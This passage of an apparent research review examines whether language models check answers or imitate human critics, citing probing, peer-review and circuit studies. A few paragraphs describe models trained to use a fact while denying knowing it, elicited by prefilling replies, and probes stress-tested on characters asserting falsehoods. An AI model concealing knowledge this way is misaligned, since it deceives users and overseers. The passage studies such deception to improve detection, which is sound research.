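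The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the model's verdict is normally correct, so a probe could learn to read either the truth or the model's upcoming output. These differ on prompts with Bob. The best type of probe mostly kept reading the truth, and recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's prompts and Alice's. It recovered 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Its AUROC was then 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that learned Bob's labels and 0.87 for one that learned correct labels on Alice's prompts.

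This is not very surprising for addition, because Bob's rule depends on the true total and a model has to work out at least part of that total to follow it. A model can apply the word-list rule without understanding the review, yet on hard questions the probe recovered 92% of the gap for reviews, compared with 81% for addition. It recovered only 40% for science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in an accompanying passage.

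The probes generalised best from the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead of the right verdict. We would expect this pattern if the model worked out the right verdict and then converted it into Bob's, like the check with an exception in the bit-counting argument. Probes alone cannot confirm that the model does this. Light fine-tuning might have left the model's earlier knowledge unusually intact, so Mallen and colleagues repeated the test with full fine-tuning. Recovery fell only from 76% to 69%.

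These models had a truthful teacher as well as a mistaken one. A critic trained only by reviewers with the same blind spot would have no truthful teacher. The OpenAI experiments come closer to that situation because Burns and colleagues trained models only on a weak teacher's labels. They then fitted probes to the models using correct labels. The probes were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for probes on the same models before that training. Training on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations.

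*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a fact in their replies, such as that the user is female, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to get a model to reveal the fact was to write the opening words of its reply and let it continue. Here too, training had changed what the model would say when asked, but had not removed the knowledge.

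### Mistakes that people and models both miss

If models inherit reviewers' habits, they should overlook the same errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gave 800 people and six models that accept images the same pieces of reasoning and asked whether each contained an error. Each person saw a picture and a description of a social situation, along with a model's moral verdict and its reasons. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

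| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error | Detection rates of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the unaltered reasoning, so some of the 39% for missing steps is probably guesswork.

The resemblance between the models' mistakes and their teachers' is consistent with imitation, but Park and colleagues have a simpler explanation. A contradiction or an invented detail is in the text, while noticing an omission requires thinking of something that isn't. That is harder for anyone, even a model that verifies claims rather than imitating critics.

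How often the models missed omissions also depended on the prompt. When asked generally to find errors, they detected 31% of omissions. When the prompt described the types of error, they detected 79%, and the false alarm rate on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The models could evidently notice many omissions that they otherwise missed. This could still be imitation, since a human reviewer would probably also do better with a list of error types.

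In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found the same weakness in AI reviews of research papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting key sentences. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak connects this with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were bad at finding deleted passages even when they had both versions of a document. A person can find them by comparing the versions line by line, so models do not seem to have picked up this weakness from people.

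Elsewhere, people and models find different things hard. Across 19 types of question in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of tasks that are easy for people, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The designers started from questions that some model had got wrong, which may exaggerate the difference, and the test measured answering questions rather than criticising answers. But if models simply copied human weaknesses, we would expect a positive correlation.

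### Mistakes that people missed and models found

Some of the clearest cases of AI exposing human mistakes involve an external proof checker, so they aren't good evidence that the model itself can verify. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. When it rejects a proof, the program has done the checking, and the model may only be reporting the result. Other tools raise the same problem to a lesser degree. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in recent papers and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions with and without tools. In astrophysics papers, the model caught 79% of the numerical errors without tools and 91% when it could run code and look things up.

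*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with hard-to-guess answers from theoretical physicists. The researchers initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. When they consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and the model's answer was right in all of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The model could run code, but no tool told it whether its answer was correct.

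The model solved the problems itself rather than criticising the physicists' solutions, which it had not seen. People found the errors because its answers disagreed with the physicists'. Comparing answers cannot reveal a mistake that the model and the physicist share, because the model's answer would match the key and count as correct.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an older set of expert-written questions. Its audit traced 86 of 98 rejected questions to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

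Studies of published papers come closer to criticism. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, then rechecks the list to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The other 53 were false alarms, almost one per paper. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

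One published paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs and described training on the first 15 million, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million. The paper's two figures are consistent with each other, and it is hard to see what surface cue could have revealed the mistake. The checker had no search tool, so it must have caught the error using what GPT-5 had learned about the dataset.

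Zubeldia and colleagues tested models on errors planted in papers too recent for the models to have seen. Nobody had reviewed these errors. With detailed instructions but no tools, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered copies. Two small models tuned for reviewing, one of them on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught less than 3% of the errors. A model that imitates reviewers who rarely check details might do about that badly. But both models are almost certainly far smaller than GPT-5.5, which could explain much of the difference.

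### What a vote of reviewers would catch

A model can outperform human reviewers and still be imitating them, because imitation alone can produce better results than the people imitated. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only to predict the next move in human chess games. A model that had seen only players rated up to 1000 played at a level of about 1500, provided that it nearly always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. Choosing this way works like a majority vote, in which a good move tends to win because many players choose it, while their blunders differ. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, a model that picks each move as often as the players did cannot beat the best of them.

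The same could happen with critics. Suppose five reviewers each catch an error with probability 0.7, independently of one another. The chance that at least three of them catch it is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Suppose five reviewers each independently catch an error with probability 0.7. A model that predicted the majority's verdict would catch 84% of such errors, more than any single reviewer. If each reviewer's probability is 0.3, the majority catches only 16%. Voting raises the catch rate only for errors that most reviewers tend to catch, and lowers it for the rest. A model's success on errors that most reviewers miss is therefore stronger evidence that it is checking the work.

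The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss different errors. If all five miss the same 30% of errors, the majority catches 70%, no more than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500, which were less varied, did not surpass those players.

An average catch rate can also mislead. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.7 chance of catching each error in one third of the errors, and a 0.1 chance for each of the rest. The average is 0.3, but a majority of five reviewers would catch 28% of all the errors, compared with 16% if every error had a 0.3 chance of being caught. A fair test needs the human catch rate for each error, or at least for each type of error.

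A vote can sometimes favor a specialist's answer. Zhang and colleagues consider players who are each expert in some positions and move at random in the others. The random votes are spread across many moves, so the expert's move wins. But reviewers who don't understand a passage usually let it pass rather than guess at random, so four of them outvote the one specialist who sees the error.

A model that imitates human critics can catch more errors if it gets several attempts. If it writes five critiques, each in the style of a different reviewer, only one of them has to identify the error.

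| Chance that one reviewer objects | Majority of five objects | At least one of five objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 41% |

The bottom row could describe a sound passage that each reviewer wrongly objects to one time in ten. Five critiques would then include at least one false alarm 41% of the time. Catching errors that most reviewers miss is impressive only if the model does not also object to everything else. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, with the best of them making 512 on ten papers.

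The physicists' errors in *TheoPhysEval* may have been individual slips, in which case a majority vote among several physicists working separately might well have produced the right answers. But the answers were unpublished, so a model could hardly predict that vote without doing much of the calculation itself.

The mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed had got past peer review. If three reviewers each had a 0.7 chance of catching such a mistake, and authors corrected whatever the reviewers caught, only about 3% of these mistakes would have survived. Each reviewer's actual chance was probably much lower, so an imitator of ordinary reviewers should have missed most of these mistakes too. However, the checker's instructions were to look only for objective mistakes, while conference reviewers also have to judge novelty and importance. The checker may have been imitating a more careful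 reader, but that would have involved checking the formulas.

Unaided reviewers found 27% of the flaws planted in Saunders and colleagues' summaries, while reviewers given the model's critiques found 45%. Imitation could easily account for the higher figure, because eight independent imitations of a reviewer who catches 27% of flaws would include at least one catch 92% of the time. If the flaws were all about equally hard to spot, imitation would be a weaker explanation for a single critique that found them much more than 27% of the time with few false alarms.

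## Internal signals that an answer is wrong

A critic's catch rate doesn't show how it reaches its verdicts. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for the basis of those verdicts in the activations of two models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They found an error signal that is present before the model processes the request to check its answer.

### First-order and second-order confidence

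Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two possible sources of confidence. In a first-order system, the signal that selects a response also sets the confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate signal that evaluates the response.

For a language model, the first-order signal is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it assigns Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.3. If it always writes the most probable answer, it writes Sydney. If it then judges its answer by the same probabilities, Sydney still scores highest, because that is how the model chose it. A separate evaluation of the finished answer might favour Canberra, and the model could then reject what it wrote.

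A first-order system can still reject its own answers. If Sydney had won with a probability of 0.4, the answer would probably be wrong by the system's own estimate, and the system could reject every answer that scores below one half. But it cannot prefer a different answer. To show that a model has second-order confidence, researchers therefore need to find that its verdicts depend on information that the answer's probabilities lack.

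Kumaran and colleagues compare the two signals to recall and recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

### Answer, verdict and revision

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and 7,227 quiz questions from a collection called TriviaQA. It had three steps:

1. The model gave a short answer, without reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
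2. A new prompt showed it the question and its answer, and told it to verify the answer and reply Y or N.
3. A last prompt added that verdict and asked what the model believed the correct answer to be.

In the second prompt, a line break token separates the model's answer from the instruction to verify it. In models of this kind, a token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction to verify.

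Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It confirmed 98% of the right answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones. It rarely rejected an answer, but these figures imply that about five in six of those it rejected were wrong. After revision, accuracy rose to 79.2%. The model always chose its most probable token, so the gain did not come from random sampling. Part of the gain may have come from reasoning, which the first prompt forbade but the revised answers often contained.

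Gemma accepted fewer wrong answers when another model had written them. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers and presented them to Gemma as a candidate's. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated field. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. This pattern is consistent with Gemma checking the answers, but also with it judging how plausible they look.

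### What the newline predicts

The researchers trained probes on the newline's activations at layer 30, about halfway through the network. They compared the probes' predictions with ones that combined the answer's probability, the stated confidence and, where it applied, the strength of the verdict or whether the answer was right.

| What the score predicts | AUROC without activations | AUROC of the newline probe |
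|---|---|---|
| The verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Among wrong answers, the answer's probability barely predicted the verdict (AUROC 0.53), while stated confidence predicted it better (0.70). The verdicts therefore depend on something that the answer's probabilities don't capture, as the second-order account predicts.

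The 0.986 measures how well Kumaran and colleagues' probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is correct. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but only 0.46 with correctness. When Gemma accepts a wrong answer, the signal at the newline usually indicates acceptance too. It is also unclear whether the second-order signal predicts correctness better than the first-order one, since stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 of the answer's own probabilities.

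The signal does not seem to come from the wording. A classifier that used word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer reached only 0.564 when predicting the verdict.

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had just called correct. Similarly, models sometimes recover from planted errors without mentioning them. The newline probe could also partly predict when Gemma would revise an answer it had called correct, with an AUROC of 0.867.

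Only about a third of the changed answers became right. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which ones, and the probe did so only slightly better than chance, at 0.614. This is weak evidence that the signal includes information about the right answer, especially since the text-only classifier reached 0.585 when predicting whether the second answer was correct. The two figures may not cover the same answers, however.

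The probe did much better on GPT-4o's wrong answers, at 0.81 to 0.86. However, Gemma had often answered those questions correctly itself, so the probe may partly have detected whether Gemma knew the answer. To try to account for such knowledge, the main experiment included a count of how many of 20 sampled answers to each question were right. Adding the probe to a baseline of that count and the model's other outputs raised the AUROC for predicting a correct second answer from 0.915 to 0.934.

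The probe also predicted successful revisions when the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its AUROC was 0.862 when Gemma had wrongly answered "neutral" and then changed its answer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, its AUROC on quiz questions was 0.679.

### Restoring and removing the signal

Probes can find information that a model does not use, so the researchers also altered the activations. They measured the effect with d′, which describes how well a yes-or-no judge tells two kinds of case apart, whatever its leaning towards yes:

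d′ = *z*(share of right answers confirmed) − *z*(share of wrong answers confirmed)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The d′ is 0 for a judge that confirms both kinds equally often. Gemma's d′ in the main experiment was 1.67.

For the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer tokens for 1,000 questions with averages at the network's input. This hid the answer from the model, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time.

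| Position restored | Layer with the largest effect | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Token after the newline | none | no recovery |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the newline alone recovered (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or 74%, of the lost d′. The layers suggest that the evaluation begins at the answer, gathers at the newline and then reaches the end of the prompt, where the model writes Y or N. Probes could also read the upcoming verdict at the token after the newline and at another a few tokens later, but restoring those positions had no effect at any layer, so the verdict did not depend on the information there.

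Removing the newline's signal by replacing its activations with an average changed d′ by at most 0.06. Doing the same to the last token of the answer reduced d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, removing the answer token's signal alone left a d′ of 0.82, and removing both left 0.31. The two positions apparently carry overlapping copies of the signal, so the model can do without the newline's copy as long as the other is intact. Researchers still prefer to study the newline because the last answer token also contains part of the answer.

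Qwen showed the same pattern of overlapping copies, but hiding the answer reduced its d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Much of its apparent error detection therefore depended only on the question, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it was responding to difficulty. A verdict based on difficulty does not check the answer, since it would be the same for a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Gemma's d′ fell almost to zero when the answer was hidden, which suggests that its verdicts did depend on the particular answer.

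### Where the signal comes from

The newline had already appeared a month earlier in a study of stated confidence, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). The study examined when a model works out the confidence it reports. The model might go back over the question and answer once someone requests a rating, or it might evaluate the answer as it finishes writing and store the result.

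Researchers first added to Gemma's activations a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. At the newline, this raised or lowered the confidence Gemma reported, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before Gemma writes its rating, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the newline.

They also copied the newline's activations from one question to another. When the copy came from a low-confidence case, the model reported less confidence in a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence cases controlled for the disruption of inserting activations from another question. Confidence fell more than in this control, so the newline's activations carried a level of confidence as well as the content of the answer.

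A further experiment blocked attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier tokens. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control block did. Blocking its attention to the newline changed up to 21%, and blocking the newline's attention to the answer in earlier layers changed about 20%. These results suggest that the model uses a stored evaluation rather than making a fresh one. But each block left most ratings unchanged, and in a longer prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect. The researchers think that the information then travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between.

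Several measures of the answer's probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the newline's activations explained 38%. Altering the token just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token, did not affect confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also concluded in the earlier study that the evaluation is separate from the process that generates the answer.

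The timing of the signal is evidence against one version of critic imitation, in which a model evaluates its answer only when prompted to act as a reviewer. It does not rule out imitation in general. In pretraining text, a grade, a correction or a comment such as "that's right" often follows an answer. Estimating a reader's reaction as soon as the answer is complete would help a model predict such text. The signal at the newline could be that estimate.

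### Wrong, or what people would call wrong

On quiz questions, an estimate of the reader's reaction would look just like a check. "Sydney" is the wrong answer to the question about Australia's capital, and people who know the answer would call it wrong, so *c* and *r* coincide in the report's notation. Most test data have the same problem, because the answer keys record what well-informed people believe.

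Common misconceptions would help distinguish a signal for error from a signal for expected objections. For example, a model might answer that a matador's cape enrages the bull because it is red. This is wrong, since bulls react to the movement, but many readers would not object. The error signal should therefore be present at the newline after that answer, while the signal for expected objections should be weak. The two studies by Kumaran and colleagues did not make this comparison.

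A truth signal might arise from predicting human text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. Tracking whether earlier statements were false helps a model predict the next one. In the paper's experiments, models first memorised facts and then, more slowly, developed an internal direction that separated true statements from false ones. This signal depends on the facts the model has memorised, so it is more than a guess about a reader's reaction. But it develops because it helps predict what people write, and it can be no more accurate than those facts.

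### Probes that found Alice's opinion

In 2022 Collin Burns and three other researchers proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without any answer key, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" (*x*⁺) and the other in "no" (*x*⁻), and trains a probe *p* to minimise

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe for giving both texts a probability near one half. The hope was that little in a model's activations besides its knowledge would meet both conditions.

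Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet these conditions. For example, a probe could give 1 for *x*⁺ and 0 for *x*⁻ when the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. Both loss terms would then be zero for every question.

The researchers also tested what probes find in practice. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them had learned to detect which word had been added.

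In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict that opinion and made little use of the review. This looks like the failure that matters for self-critique, since a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting what some person thinks. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may instead have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, a surface cue like the matching figures that some attention heads compare in arithmetic.

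Their next experiment is harder to explain that way. Alice answered a few example questions about the topics of texts. She disliked capitalism, so she always answered wrongly when the text was about a company. She gave no opinion on the final text, but when it was about a company, almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer she would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods that also used no answer key mostly predicted the correct topic.

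Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained information about the truth as well as the opinion. But people have to supply those labels. Where they are mistaken, a probe may learn to predict human opinion instead of the truth, and we couldn't tell from its high score.

The difficulty persists in later work. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a right and a wrong solution to each of a set of maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

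The same researchers used statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. Combining many probes sometimes helped, but not reliably. Another team's technique for removing such distractions did not reliably help either.

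Probes trained on labels can also go wrong if the labels fit more than one interpretation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on examples where the correct answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give, so the training could not determine which of the two the probes detected. When the model's role then required a false answer, the probes still tracked the truth in the middle layers but reversed in later ones. Adding training examples where the two answers differ can help separate them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise tested eight existing probes on characters who assert falsehoods, and found that the probes differed mainly in their training data. A probe for a critic's error signal would also need training examples that include errors people accept and truths they reject.

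### How much the text gives away

An error signal is also less interesting if the text reveals as much as the activations do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and the ceiling is how well the whole input can predict it. The useful figure is then

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

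where each term is the share of variation explained. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe explained 0.64 of the variation, the floor was 0.01 and the ceiling 0.82, so the probe recovered 78% of the available range. On different data its raw score fell to 0.40, but the ceiling had fallen to 0.47 and the floor had risen to 0.09, so it still recovered about 82%. The raw scores alone would have suggested that the model had become worse at representing the property. Garg also re-examined four influential studies that had probed language models, one of them for truth. Against a floor computed from the input text alone, some of their claims hold up, but the text itself largely accounts for others.

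When a model writes out long reasoning, the text alone can predict whether its answer is right almost as well as its activations can. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A probe on the activations predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model wrote about checking or backtracking, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

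The difference is probably real, because its confidence interval excludes zero, but it is smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. When they controlled for five variables, including the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problem, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.73 and 0.72. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap, but their text classifier saw only the first step of the reasoning.

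Other comparisons also show small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another, over outputs alone. On a second task the gain was below 0.005, but predictions from the outputs alone were already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which is within the noise. The paper contrasts correctness with whether a model refuses or makes something up. The model itself determines which it does, so its activations must contain that information, but correctness depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. This distinction helps explain why Kumaran and colleagues' probe predicted the verdict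 much better than it tracked correctness.

### Failures that the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues also asked which failures the probe detects. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They treated an attempt as lost from a given point on if at most one in ten restarts succeeded from that point and from every later point tested. They counted the probe as missing a failure if, at the last step, it gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

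| What went wrong | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was out of reach from the start | 72% | 80% |
| One step made the attempt unrecoverable | 71% | 81% |
| The attempt was still recoverable at every point tested | 49% | 47% |

The signal may come from a conflict between the answer the model gave and a better one it could have produced. If the model would also fail on another try, it would have no right answer to compare with the wrong one, and little in its activations would mark the mistake. This would fit the argument that checking is easy only where a model already has a procedure for solving or testing the problem.

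The probe itself may be responsible for part of the pattern, though. A second probe, which read the same activations but was trained differently, reversed the order. At 8B, the original probe scored an attempt that one step had ruined above a recoverable one 76% of the time, compared with only 40% for the second probe. The second probe's training labels included the success rates of the restarts, which may have taught it to score recoverable attempts higher. Since the activations can support either ranking, the miss rates depend on the probe as well as the model.

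The researchers then tried to locate the step that ruined an attempt. Their baseline was a rule based only on length, which always selected the step a fixed fraction of the way through. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the correct one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained specifically for the task averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, which reached 42.9% against the rule's 50.3%. An average of five probes for the 4B model beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training schemes, so the activations may hold a little information about the step's location.

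Noise in the labels may have hidden more of the signal. A handful of restarts gives only a rough estimate of when an attempt is lost, and for about half of the attempts the researchers had read the activations for the last step too early in the text. The target also differs from what a human marker would look for. A model can make a mistake and still have a good chance of correcting it for several more steps before the attempt is lost. A check that correctly identified the mistake would then be scored as choosing the wrong step.

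## Circuits that carry out the check

A probe can find an error signal without revealing how the model computes it. To learn how, researchers trace the computation through the network and look for the part responsible, called a circuit. They have done this for a few simple tasks in which a model gives a verdict on a solution.

### What a circuit is and how to find one

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. Each attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and copies more information from those with higher weights. The feed-forward block then processes the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

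Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph. The components are nodes, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first one's output can feed into the second. A circuit is a small part of this graph that can produce a certain behaviour without the rest. To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep the values on its edges, replace those on all the other edges with values from a different prompt, and check whether the behaviour persists.

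Patching every edge in turn would take too long. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 has 84,715 edges at each token position. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each of two prompts and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive the output is to each part of the network. For each edge,

effect ≈ (value in run A − value in run B) × slope

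where the slope is the change in the output score per unit of change in the value. Suppose the value is 5 in one run and 2 in the other, and the model's preference for "invalid" over "valid" rises by 0.1 per unit. Patching the edge should then raise that preference by about 0.3. The estimate treats the response as a straight line, so it can be wrong where the response bends.

### When the same wrong number appears twice

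*The Validation Gap* applied this method to four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The prompt gives a short solution, and the model completes the sentence "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the final answer or in both. They paired each flawed solution with a sound one, and a model passed only if it judged both correctly, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

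| Model | "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." | "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." | "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The models did far worse when the two numbers matched. Qwen-2.5-Math, which was nearly perfect on the other errors, did worst. All four models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right total every time they had to complete the sum themselves.

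To find the circuits, the researchers ranked the edges by estimated effect and added them, starting with the top 100, until the circuit reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's preference for the right verdict. This took between 100 and about 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuits for the first two kinds of error shared 49 edges, which alone reproduced about 80% of that preference on either kind. If the model caught a wrong sum by redoing it, one would expect the two circuits to differ more.

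The circuits contain attention heads that respond to whether the digits of two numbers match, which the researchers call consistency heads. One of them is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. When the solution gives 13 twice or 16 twice, this head strongly links both digits of the final answer to the same digits in the sum. When one number is 13 and the other is 16, it links only the 1s. Other heads respond to digits that differ. This kind of comparison does not use the 5 or the 8.

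To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same error, 16, in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the sum was wrong, and used six random heads as a control. Changing the consistency heads made the model much better at rejecting the repeated error. The other three models also improved, and in Qwen-2.5-Math the researchers changed only two heads.

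The patched models gave the right verdict because the patched heads carried the pattern of a mismatch, even though the two numbers still agreed. This is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict. However, the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the experiment shows the effect of an exaggerated mismatch signal, and the heads' normal influence may be smaller.

### A verdict that comes before the sum

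The models accepted 16 as the sum of 5 and 8 even though they could add the two numbers correctly. To find out why, the researchers looked for the circuits that compute the total and found most of their edges in the higher layers, whereas the comparison of digits happens in the lower and middle layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, probes could read the correct total only from the higher layers, so the consistency heads have already compared the digits by the time the model computes 13. The researchers call this separation and the accompanying difference in performance the validation gap.

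They then took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated total and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Every total in the experiment starts with 1, and after reading that 1, the model predicts the second digit. The late activations there probably contain the correct second digit, 3, and the intervention combines it with the incorrect 6 before the middle layers compare anything. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on errors in the sum alone. Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved a great deal, and Llama improved modestly.

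The timing may not be the whole explanation. Phi-3 fits it well, because probes could read the total from its middle layers and it caught more repeated errors than the other models. But Qwen-2.5-Math's middle layers also held some information about the total, and that model caught almost none. Sun and colleagues trained error detectors on Phi-3's activations at the equals sign. In deeper layers, the detectors could tell whether the model's own answer to a sum was correct more than 90% of the time. Evidently, a model can have the information needed for a check and still often fail to use it.

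These results cover additions of two single-digit numbers in small models that had to answer with one word. If a model first writes out its reasoning, a result such as "13" enters the next step at the lowest layer, where the consistency heads can compare it with 16. Writing out the reasoning may thus do what the researchers did by hand. Larger models can also catch errors that leave a text consistent, as the GPT-5 checker did with the false dataset size.

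The method can also produce circuits that fail to reproduce a model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. In one task, a sentence names two people and the small model GPT-2 has to identify which of them received something. Four circuits matched the model's choice on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Restoring attention heads that one circuit had left out raised its match on errors from 14% to 75%. *The Validation Gap* also traced its circuits on prompts where the models gave the right verdict, so the case for consistency heads as a cause of the failures rests mainly on the patching, where the researchers tested the failures directly.

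### Comparing an attempt with a target

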